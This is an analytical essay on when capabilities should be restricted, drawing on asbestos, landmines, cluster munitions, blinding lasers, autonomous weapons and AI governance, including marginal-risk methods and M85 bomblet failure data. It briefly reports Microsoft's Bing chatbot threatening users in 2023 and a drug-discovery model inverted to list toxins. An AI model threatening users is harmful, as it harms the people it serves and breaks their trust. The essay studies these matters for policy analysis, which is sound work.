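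Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants, with instructions that a recruiter should read every application. If busy recruiters will predictably reject everyone below a certain score, a foreseeable-misuse rule would not let the company dismiss this as the customer's mistake. The company might have to remove the single score or show the reasons for it. Canada's asbestos cement would have fared badly under the same rule, because home repairers would obviously cut the sheets with ordinary saws, and no design change would have made that safe. The rule can therefore lead to something like a ban, but only after the manufacturer has looked for a better design and failed to find one.

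The rule is a middle position, but it leaves a lot to judgment. The provider makes the first assessment of what is foreseeable, and has a commercial reason to foresee few risks. The duty also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does little about determined criminals whom no design would stop. A few reported incidents will probably settle many arguments about foreseeability, because it is hard to call something unforeseeable after it has happened more than once.

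The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus was published on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due to comply in August 2026, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products. The delay is partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that should explain what the requirements mean in practice. Nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will read "foreseeable".

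### Does the record reflect the worst users?

The military experts of 1994 made the most common objection to this view, that other people are responsible for the bad record. Blagden's study is a reasonable answer, but it has weaknesses. He had only open sources, which said little about anti-personnel mines. Historians are also more likely to mention a minefield that killed someone than one that engineers removed without incident. The ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the work. By 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions, but the ICRC had invited endorsements, so they are not a representative sample. Still, Blagden noted that governments mostly gave no factual evidence for their claims of responsible use, so the objection had even less evidence than his study.

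A better reply is that weapons do not stay with careful users. In Korea, Chinese troops regularly dug up United Nations mines to reuse the explosives, and the Viet Cong took mines from American minefields and ammunition dumps. The ICRC's *Cluster munitions* raised a similar concern that governments would transfer their old stocks to other countries or to armed groups. If careless users get weapons from careful ones, a government cannot judge the careful ones separately. This reply is much weaker for a capability that stays under the supplier's control, because the supplier can cut off the worst users without restricting the others.

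A ban also makes the record of use more biased. The states most worried about civilian harm have mostly given up cluster munitions, so they no longer contribute to the record. According to Mines Action Canada, the states that used these weapons in the latest reporting period were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belongs to the convention. Their use does not reliably predict what a state such as Norway would do if it readopted cluster munitions.

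### Old versions and a single war

In its case about amphiboles, Canada argued that the record reflected an older product. Governments still argue this way about weapons. Norwegian People's Aid cites Lithuania's notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention as a recent example of the claim that the technology has made "significant advancements". When it re-released the report by King and colleagues in 2025, the organisation replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development would meaningfully change the report's conclusions.

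The objection is legitimate in general, since a redesign can make an old record irrelevant if it removes the cause of the earlier harm. Droege and Brehm argue that self-destruct mechanisms in mines remove that cause only in part. A mine that will destroy itself within weeks still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child in the meantime, and some of the mechanisms will fail. Similarly, dense cement kept fibres from escaping from an intact sheet, but not when somebody sawed it. In both cases the manufacturers fixed a real problem but left another that was also in the record.

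People can also fairly object that an exact failure rate shouldn't be drawn from one war. A rate from southern Lebanon reflects the ground, the age of the stock and the way one army fired it, and may be quite different elsewhere. The general finding that bomblets leave dangerous duds behind has wider support, since Norwegian People's Aid says it has cleared them in more than 20 countries over three decades.

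### The missing benefits

The most serious objection to restricting a weapon on its record of use is that a count of casualties leaves out the soldiers and towns the weapon saved. The ICRC has answered this objection on military grounds. The officers who endorsed the 1996 study thought that anti-personnel mines had limited military value, because attackers can breach minefields fairly quickly and the mines injure and hamper the side that lays them. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) adds that coalition forces got through the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003. For cluster munitions, Ahmed and Abeel cite a 2008 study by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found no evidence that they were better than the alternatives by enough to be indispensable.

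This evidence is weaker than the ICRC suggests. The Norwegian researchers also found that cluster weapons had a "satisfactory or adequate effect against most targets", and a weapon can save lives without being indispensable. Baghdad's defenders faced one of the best-equipped armies in the world, but in 2023 Russian minefields did a lot to stall Ukraine's counteroffensive. Those fields also contained anti-tank mines, though, and Blagden had complained decades earlier that hardly anyone had studied what anti-personnel mines add. Droege and Brehm point out that in 2024 the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian armed forces saw no need to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Both governments left anyway, so they evidently weighed the benefits differently.

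Campaigners also argue that armies should have to prove a weapon's benefit, since they have the operational records. *Out of Balance* (2011), by the British campaign group Article 36, criticised the United Kingdom for describing the military value of cluster munitions in "extremely positive abstract terms" while offering no substantive evidence of how its forces assessed the harm to civilians. The demand for proof is reasonable, because if an army has used a weapon for decades and cannot show what it gained, the gain was probably modest. This inference is less reliable for a weapon meant to deter, because successful deterrence leaves no battle to study.

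## Two other views: compare with the alternatives, or act before there is a record

The two arguments so far judge a capability by how people could use it or by how they have used it. Some writers instead compare the world with the proposed restriction to the world without it. They point out that neither a demonstration of safe use nor a bad record shows how much the restriction would change. Others object that for a few capabilities, a comparison that waits for evidence will come too late, because the first serious misuse could kill a very large number of people.

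### What a restriction would change

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the misuse a restriction prevents and the legitimate use it stops the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply a restriction's targetedness by the ratio of misuse's total harm to legitimate use's total value, and count the restriction as worthwhile if the result is more than 1. That ratio depends on the misuse rate and on how bad the average misuse is. If there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and it does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the ratio is 1 and even a total ban would prevent as much harm as the good it stopped.

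Targetedness depends partly on how well the restriction distinguishes misuse from legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program for recognising AI-written text, which detected 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter that had the same error rates and blocked everything it flagged would have a targetedness of about 2.9, so it would be worthwhile only if misuse did at least 35% as much harm as legitimate use did good.

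A restriction's effect on misuse should be measured by the share of total harm it prevents. It is easy to overestimate this share by counting blocked attempts, because a criminal whom one company's filter turns away may do the same thing with another company's product, in which case the filter has prevented no harm.

Despite their general preference for measures that act after the misuse, Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, think a restriction on the capability itself is most justified when "some or all" of three conditions hold:

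- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Later measures do not work well enough alone.
- It is possible to restrict access in a targeted way.

This wording doesn't make clear how many conditions are enough. The second condition alone is surely not enough, since nobody needs to restrict a capability that does little harm.

All three conditions arguably held in one of their examples. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Populations are hard to defend against chemical weapons, and punishment comes after the deaths. A developer could keep such a program on its own servers, block results above a certain toxicity, and exempt approved researchers working on countermeasures.

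However, the researchers had built the program from public data and software, so other people could build one too. Anderljung and Hazell think the restriction would still help by reducing the number of people able to do this. But they expect controls on the physical steps to matter more, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders. A comparison with the alternatives can therefore support a restriction while showing that it should not be the main defence.

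### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed method for making such comparisons. The method has six steps for assessing how much risk open-weight models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper applies it to several threats, including the making of sexual images of real people without their consent.

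1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. In this case it is mostly individuals and online groups, who alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. Describe the risk that existed already. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which relied on simpler machine learning, had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
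3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. But the software runs on ordinary computers and had already spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can train an open model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no technical skill can use it. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.
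5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on an iPhone, so it is not feasible to stop them from spreading. It is feasible to act against versions that people have tailored for this purpose, and against the sharing of the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will keep misusing the old ones, and the images can still circulate on small or encrypted platforms.

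Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here and that defence would be hard. But a ban on open image models would not necessarily have helped much, because people already had the models on their devices by the time of the analysis. Restricting a capability may bring little benefit even when the capability adds considerable risk, especially once it has spread.

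In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for another threat, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no attackers who had succeeded at this with an open model, and they said their judgment assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) now lists sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the ways in which the most advanced models worsen threats to national security. The earlier judgment may have been right at the time, but a finding of low marginal risk needs regular review.

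Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies could not establish an added risk on their own. The method itself does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it covers only the harm side of Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off. It also cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of.

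### Small increments and a large total

Suppose a regulator allows any new AI model that adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, compared with the models already available. After fifty releases, the chance could be almost fifty points higher, even though every release passed the test. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that developers could get a large increase past such a test by splitting it into smaller steps, and that the total risk grows faster with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

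The post also estimated, admittedly naively, that one developer's marginal risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total, since there are three to ten leading developers. A reader replied that it could be far smaller. In the reader's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever succeeds first has a 10% chance of having made it safe, and a safe one prevents later disasters. The total risk is then:

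(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3%

With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.9 points. This corrects the estimate but makes the underlying problem look worse, because each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 points given the other two. Their three contributions sum to less than 9 points, although the total is 89, because any one developer would probably be enough to cause the disaster.

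Whether marginal risk is a good guide therefore depends on who is deciding. In the example, a company acting alone can lower the risk by about 3 points, while a government that could stop all three developers could lower it by 89. Marginal risk may be a sensible guide for the company, but it may be very misleading for a government that assesses each company separately.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the AI developer manages catastrophic risks, makes an argument similar to the company's. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whatever its rivals did. It now says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety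 restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive cited competition as one reason. The argument may be correct for a single company, but every rival can use it too, so it supports a rule that binds them all. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the problem is the choice of baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible because the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. They worry that companies using a competitor's model as the baseline might weaken their safeguards to match the competitor's. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons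 in some form.

Matching a careless rival leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if would-be misusers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Accidents are different because the harm from, say, a chatbot's dangerous medical advice grows with the number of people who use the chatbot, whatever other companies do.

Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning to a legal defence. A worker has spent time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them was enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

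Comparing each release with a fixed baseline makes the accumulation visible. In the example above, the fiftieth release would show an increase of nearly fifty points and fail the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, or with the most dangerous models now available. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline when it considers whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

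The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while moving baselines allow "risk creep". Someone also has to be responsible for the total risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave out how to combine separate risks into an overall judgment. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, and an airline cannot relax its standards because a competitor has had more crashes.

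So the objection defeats a baseline that moves with every release, but it is much weaker against asking what a restriction would change, provided the restriction covers everyone who contributes to the risk.

### Acting before there is a record

Even with a fixed baseline, an analyst needs evidence of harm, or at least of what a capability can do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that insists on strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect certain risks. Some harms are hard to measure, some have no precedent, and companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

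Their example of an unprecedented harm is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They do not conclude that governments should ban whatever might be dangerous, and they accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these rules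 produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

This is a persuasive case for gathering evidence, but anyone who wants to restrict a capability in advance needs a further premise about the stakes. Let p be the chance that a catastrophe happens while society waits for a record, L the harm it would do, and B the benefit that an early restriction would sacrifice. If the restriction would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when:

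p × L > B

With a 1% chance of a million deaths, waiting leads to 10,000 deaths on average, so the capability's benefits would have to be very large to justify the delay. Waiting is also harder to reverse, because a government can lift a restriction it no longer needs but usually cannot recall a capability that has spread. The condition can hold because L is enormous or because B is close to zero, and the second seems to better explain the best-known weapons ban of this type.

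### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons, the fourth to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. It also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. No army had used them widely, so supporters of the ban had almost no record of injuries in war. They relied on what was known about how lasers affect the eye and about the consequences of blindness.

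The danger was not imaginary. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company had begun to offer a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. But several things made agreement easy:

- The ban covered little that armies wanted. They could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that occurs as a side effect of legitimate military use.
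- Negotiators could define the effect precisely. They set the threshold for permanent blindness at eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes, with no prospect of recovery.
- The likely victims were soldiers, so each government was also protecting its own troops from a weapon that might become cheap and common.
- Few careers, companies or military plans depended on the weapon yet.

B was very small in the inequality above, because an army that can already shoot an enemy gains little from being able to blind him. The protocol is therefore good evidence that governments can act before there is a record when they give up little by doing so, but weaker evidence that they will do so for a weapon they value.

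### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, are a harder case. Human Rights Watch cited the laser protocol as a model for banning them in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). But there is a serious argument that these weapons could protect civilians.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who someone is. It feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and could record and report violations by the people it works with. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any proposed attack that would break rules drawn from the law or the mission's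 orders.

Arkin's evidence was mostly about how badly humans behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin therefore set a standard that machines should behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. His claim is partly in-principle, because it is about machines that could exist, and partly marginal, because it compares them with the people they would replace. He favoured a moratorium until machines met the standard, but not a permanent ban.

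The best-known reply from campaigners is *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They doubted that a machine could read people's intentions. Suppose, for example, that a mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third person running at it. They added that a machine without anger also has no compassion, and that a dictator's soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. They also argued that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible if a machine killed civilians unlawfully.

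Machine recognition has improved a great deal since 2012, so the toy guns are now a less convincing example. The points about dictators and responsibility do not depend on how accurate recognition is. They also expose a weakness in Arkin's case. He assumes that armies would install something like the ethical governor and leave it switched on, but an army that wants to kill civilians would presumably do neither. The campaigners' case, however, relies heavily on human compassion, and the survey Arkin cited is a reason not to expect too much of it.

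Nearly all the conditions that made the laser protocol easy to agree on are missing for autonomous weapons. Autonomy is a matter of degree and may depend on software in an otherwise ordinary drone, so it is hard to define what a treaty would forbid. Armies want autonomy, partly because an autonomous drone can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link. A ban may also no longer come before first use, since Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that such weapons might already have been used in Libya and Ukraine.

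Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a group of experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and in 2023 Anderljung and Hazell described international negotiations as largely stalled. Armies can keep gaining experience with the weapons during the negotiations.

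### Can precaution block anything?

Critics of precaution say that a rule against possible catastrophes would stop almost all new technologies, because somebody can imagine each of them causing one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Arkin's argument similarly implies that if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban is dangerous too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, object that estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Without a credible p, people can use the inequality above to justify whatever they already believe.

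The usual answer is to limit precaution to a narrow class of harms. The Frontier Model Forum says that the special safety frameworks of AI companies are most useful for risks with four features:

- The model adds risk beyond existing tools.
- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a credible pathway to it.
- It could happen very quickly or be irreversible.

These criteria would exclude most new technologies, and because they require added risk, precaution can be used alongside the comparison with alternatives. The weak point is the word "credible", because the Forum accepts that a pathway can be credible even if the harm is unlikely, and that developers have limited evidence for judging it. The companies also have a commercial interest in keeping the list short.

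Even narrow criteria for precaution can be applied broadly. In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb and colleagues reserved the precautionary principle for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They then applied it to genetically modified crops, which farmers had grown commercially since the 1990s. A clean record did not change their conclusion, because it is weak evidence against a rare disaster. That reasoning is valid, but it would keep a restriction in place indefinitely if nothing else could count as evidence of safety.

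A precautionary restriction is easier to defend if its supporters say in advance what would end it. Arkin's moratorium has this advantage over a permanent ban, because it would lapse once machines were shown to do better than soldiers. Governments would still have to agree on the test and whether results from a test range were good enough.

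## Do safeguards that pass tests work in war? Cluster munitions and landmines

The self-destruct fuze in the M85 bomblet and the timer in American self-destructing mines are two safeguards that have been both tested on ranges and used in war. Clearance teams reported far more unexploded weapons of both kinds than the test results had implied. The safeguards did fail more often in war than in tests, but part of the gap comes from different definitions of failure.

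### How the M85 destroys itself

The M85 is a metal cylinder about 4 cm wide that weighs just under 300 grams. Israel Military Industries designed it because older American bomblets failed so often, and the type of artillery shell that Israel used in Lebanon carried 49 of them. King and colleagues explain what has to happen between the gun and the ground:

1. A time fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back. They keep the fast spin of the shell.
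2. The spin forces out a pin that locks a small slide inside each bomblet's fuze. A ribbon on top catches the air and unscrews the striker, which was also holding the slide in place.
3. The slide moves across and brings the detonator under the striker, so the bomblet is now armed. The same movement lights a slow-burning delay charge.
4. When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator. If the bomblet does not explode, the delay charge should fire the detonator instead, normally five to seven seconds after landing.

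The self-destruct mechanism, a delay charge, is only a partial backup. It cannot destroy a bomblet that never arms, for example because the ribbon tore off or the slide jammed. It also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

By 2007 the M85 was the only self-destructing bomblet that any army was known to have used in war, so it was the natural test case for the proposal to exempt such bomblets from the cluster munitions treaty. Other designs were unlikely to do better. Many of the governments that stocked it claimed that fewer than 1% became duds. British commanders who fired it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. That was also the rate in acceptance tests, where 22 of 2,940 bomblets failed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. A bomb disposal expert who worked around Basra afterwards remembered finding two to four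 duds per shell, which would be 4% to 8%, but nobody there kept systematic records.

### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Israel did not say how many M85 bomblets it fired in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, or where, so King and colleagues estimated the number at each site from the debris. Every shell leaves an empty casing and a heavy base part, and usually a crater. The researchers used these remains to estimate how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance teams then searched the surface, used detectors to a depth of 20 cm, and photographed each dud.

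Clearance groups had reported 107 places with duds from either the M85 or a near-identical bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism. The researchers confirmed 19 of these as M85 sites and studied six in detail. At three, the debris was good enough for them to calculate a failure rate.

| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British stock, tested in Norway in 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
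| Norwegian stock, tested in 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Some of the researchers' choices kept these figures low. At the first site they assumed four shells, but there were probably three, and using that number would have raised the rate to about 13%. They also left out duds from shells that had failed to open properly. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds, bringing the total in the landowner's valley to 49. Counting them would have raised that site's rate to 25%. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the bomblet works, but it understates how many duds were left on the ground.

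The sample is small, however. The three sites had at most eight shells between them, and the Bafliyah figure comes from a single shell, so the true rate for shells like it could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The sample also omits any strike that left no duds, because nobody would have reported it. If the true rate were 1%, this omission would inflate the measured rate by less than two percentage points. Three shells would leave at least one dud 77% of the time, and counting only those strikes would raise the average to about 1.3%. For single shells, it would rise to 2.6%.

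A more serious possible bias is that people were quicker to report the worst sites. The researchers could search only sites assigned by the local mine action centre, which set its priorities by location, not by the number of duds. This reduces the bias but may not remove it. At another M85 site, the charity MAG estimated a dud rate of only 1.5% to 3% after a short visit, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

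The 10% figure is a rough estimate for Lebanon, not a fixed property of the weapon. But the results are very hard to reconcile with a 1% failure rate. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, a shell would leave six or more duds about once in 100,000 firings.

### Why the test results looked better

The Norwegian tests of 2006 were among the most careful that any country had run. Gunners fired 192 shells at a flat field of sand and gravel, while sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. But the tests provided very little evidence about the self-destruct mechanism, because only 35 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on impact. The mechanism destroyed 26 of these, or about three quarters. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

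The good result was therefore mostly due to the impact fuze, which works best on hard ground. In mud, snow or thick vegetation, more bomblets land too softly to set it off. If a fifth of the armed bomblets failed on impact and the self-destruct mechanism still destroyed three quarters of those, about 5% of all bomblets would be armed duds. Adding the 1% that never armed in Norway would give a failure rate of about 6%, even though every component was as reliable as in the test.

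Soft ground can't be the main explanation for Lebanon, though, because most of the ground there was hard and stony. King and colleagues describe the conditions as favourable in other ways too. The shells had been properly stored, and professional gun crews fired them from their own territory without coming under artillery fire. When the researchers examined the duds, and those from the Norwegian tests, they found several physical causes:

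- As bomblets leave the shell, one can lever against the next and crush the opening of its fuze, so that the slide cannot move.
- Very fast spin can break or bend parts of the fuze. In Norway the failure rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one, which makes the shell spin faster. Israel has guns that can use a larger charge still.
- Bomblets collide in the air, or one explodes early and its fragments damage the others.
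- Explosive parts fail. In some duds the delay charge had burned without setting off the bomblet.

About half the Lebanese duds from shells that opened normally had fully armed, compared with 9 of the 104 duds in Norway. At an overall failure rate of 10% in Lebanon, the share of bomblets that armed and still failed was 5%, up from about 0.1% in Norway, and the share that never armed was 5%, up from 1%. The ground cannot explain the increase in bomblets that never armed, because bomblets arm in the air.

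Age may explain some of the rest. Israel's bomblets dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the ones tested in Norway. Leon Springer, a fuze specialist for the US Army, has warned that delay charges of this kind are very sensitive to ageing, but King and colleagues doubted that such a small difference in age mattered much. They established that results in tests and in war differed greatly, but not how much each cause contributed, so it is unclear how much a more realistic test would have helped. They also doubted that such a test was practical. No test range can reproduce every combination of ground, weather and tired gunners, and searching for duds in deep mud is slow and dangerous.

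Some of the claims also depended on a narrow definition of failure. Israel Military Industries advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only duds that had armed. The comparable figure in Lebanon was about 5%, more than 80 times higher. Counting only armed duds is also doubtful because unarmed ones can explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded, though the researchers had expected none to.

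### A better bomblet, but a great many of them

King and colleagues accept that the M85 failed significantly less often than the older American bomblets Israel also fired. Even in tests, the older types had failure rates of between 3% and 23%, according to Human Rights Watch. The mine action centre in southern Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic rate for all the bomblets used in the war. It is not clear how much of the M85's advantage came from self-destruction, since it was also newer than many of the American bomblets and had an original design with high-quality parts. Still, a 10% failure rate is much better than 25% for anyone who lives near a target.

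Even a low failure rate leaves many duds when millions of bomblets are fired. Reports in the Israeli media suggested that Israel fired around four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon. At a failure rate of 25%, that leaves a million duds. If all of them had performed as well as the M85 did, there would have been about 400,000. Even if all had met the 1% standard, about 40,000 would have remained in an area where farmers had to return to their fields.

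The 2025 re-release of the report by King and colleagues compares a missile with one large warhead to a version that carries 950 bomblets. If both had a failure rate of 10%, 500 of the single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds and 500 of the cluster missiles would leave 47,500. So although all weapons leave some duds, as is often pointed out, cluster weapons can leave far more at the same failure rate. A child can also pick up a small bomblet more easily than a missile warhead buried in the ground.

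A safeguard can also change how people use a weapon. King and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Human Rights Watch that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 with less care. There is little evidence of this effect, but it is plausible and potentially important. An army with a better fuze could cancel out the improvement by firing twice as many bomblets or firing them closer to houses. In April 2007 an unexploded M85 killed a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata when she disturbed it while gardening.

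### Self-destructing mines in the Gulf War

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, explains how American self-destructing landmines work. When an aircraft or gun scatters them, each mine receives an arming signal, checks its own circuits, and explodes at once if the check fails. Otherwise it stays active until somebody triggers it or its electronic timer detonates it after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting. If the timer fails, the battery should run down within 120 days and leave the mine inert.

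The Pentagon said its mines' self-destruct feature worked 99.99% of the time and the battery backup more than 99.999% of the time. Over 14 years it had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, and none was still live afterwards. American forces recorded using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. But an American contractor, Conventional Munitions Systems, reported finding 1,977 in just one of the seven sectors Kuwait had set up for clearing the battlefield.

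| Type of mine | Recorded as used in the whole war | Reported as found in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator anti-tank, dropped by aircraft | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator anti-personnel, dropped by aircraft | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM anti-tank, fired by artillery | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM anti-personnel, fired by artillery | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

One row cannot be right, because it lists 746 mines found out of 432 fired. The Department of Defense stressed this discrepancy in its reply to a draft of the study. It said that the contractor had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of different mines. It also complained that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance and had implied without evidence that American mines injured American troops. The department was right that there was no such evidence. The services attributed 81 American casualties to mines but none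 to American mines, although nobody had identified the type of mine in 46 of these cases.

GAO never resolved the mismatch, but it noted that the Pentagon had offered no figures of its own. There were also reasons to trust the contractor. Kuwait paid it by the area it cleared, so it had nothing to gain by inflating the count. The Pentagon's own manager for mines visited the operation and thought the contractor's staff kept thorough and accurate records of what they found. The Army later used the same data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield.

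The mismatch also matters less than the Pentagon suggested. Even without the 746 doubtful mines, 1,231 remain, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war.

Unrecorded use of mines by American forces cannot explain the 1,977 that the contractor reported finding. The records were poor. The Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields, and one of its reports said that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them. But American forces took only about 2.2 million mines to the region. If they had used every one, a failure rate of 0.01% would have left about 220. Leaving 1,977 would have required almost 20 million mines, more than the entire American stockpile at the time. Either the contractor misidentified most of what it found, or far more than 0.01% of the mines failed to destroy themselves.

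The Army's own field manual supports the higher figure. According to its 1998 edition, 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended". At that rate, the Gulf War would have left about 2,400 to 5,900 unexploded mines, so finding nearly 2,000 in one sector would not be surprising. An Army study in 2000 reported higher dud rates for the artillery-fired anti-tank mine: more than 7% with the shorter timer and more than 10% with the longer one.

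These figures may contradict the proving ground results less than they appear to, because a mine that never arms presumably never self-destructs. In tests of the Gator system, about 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines used in 1991 would have remained on the ground even if no timer had failed. The Pentagon did not offer this explanation, but it would explain why the proving ground tests left no live mines while thousands of unexploded ones remained in the desert. Similarly, the manufacturer's figure for the M85 was low because it left out bomblets that never armed.

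The Pentagon's way of counting is reasonable if unarmed mines are inert. The contractor's staff did not believe they were, and treated all the mines as dangerous. Some staff thought they had seen Gator mines explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died, and suspected the desert heat was the cause. This is only their impression, but the M85 duds in the cement mixers are a reason to take it seriously.

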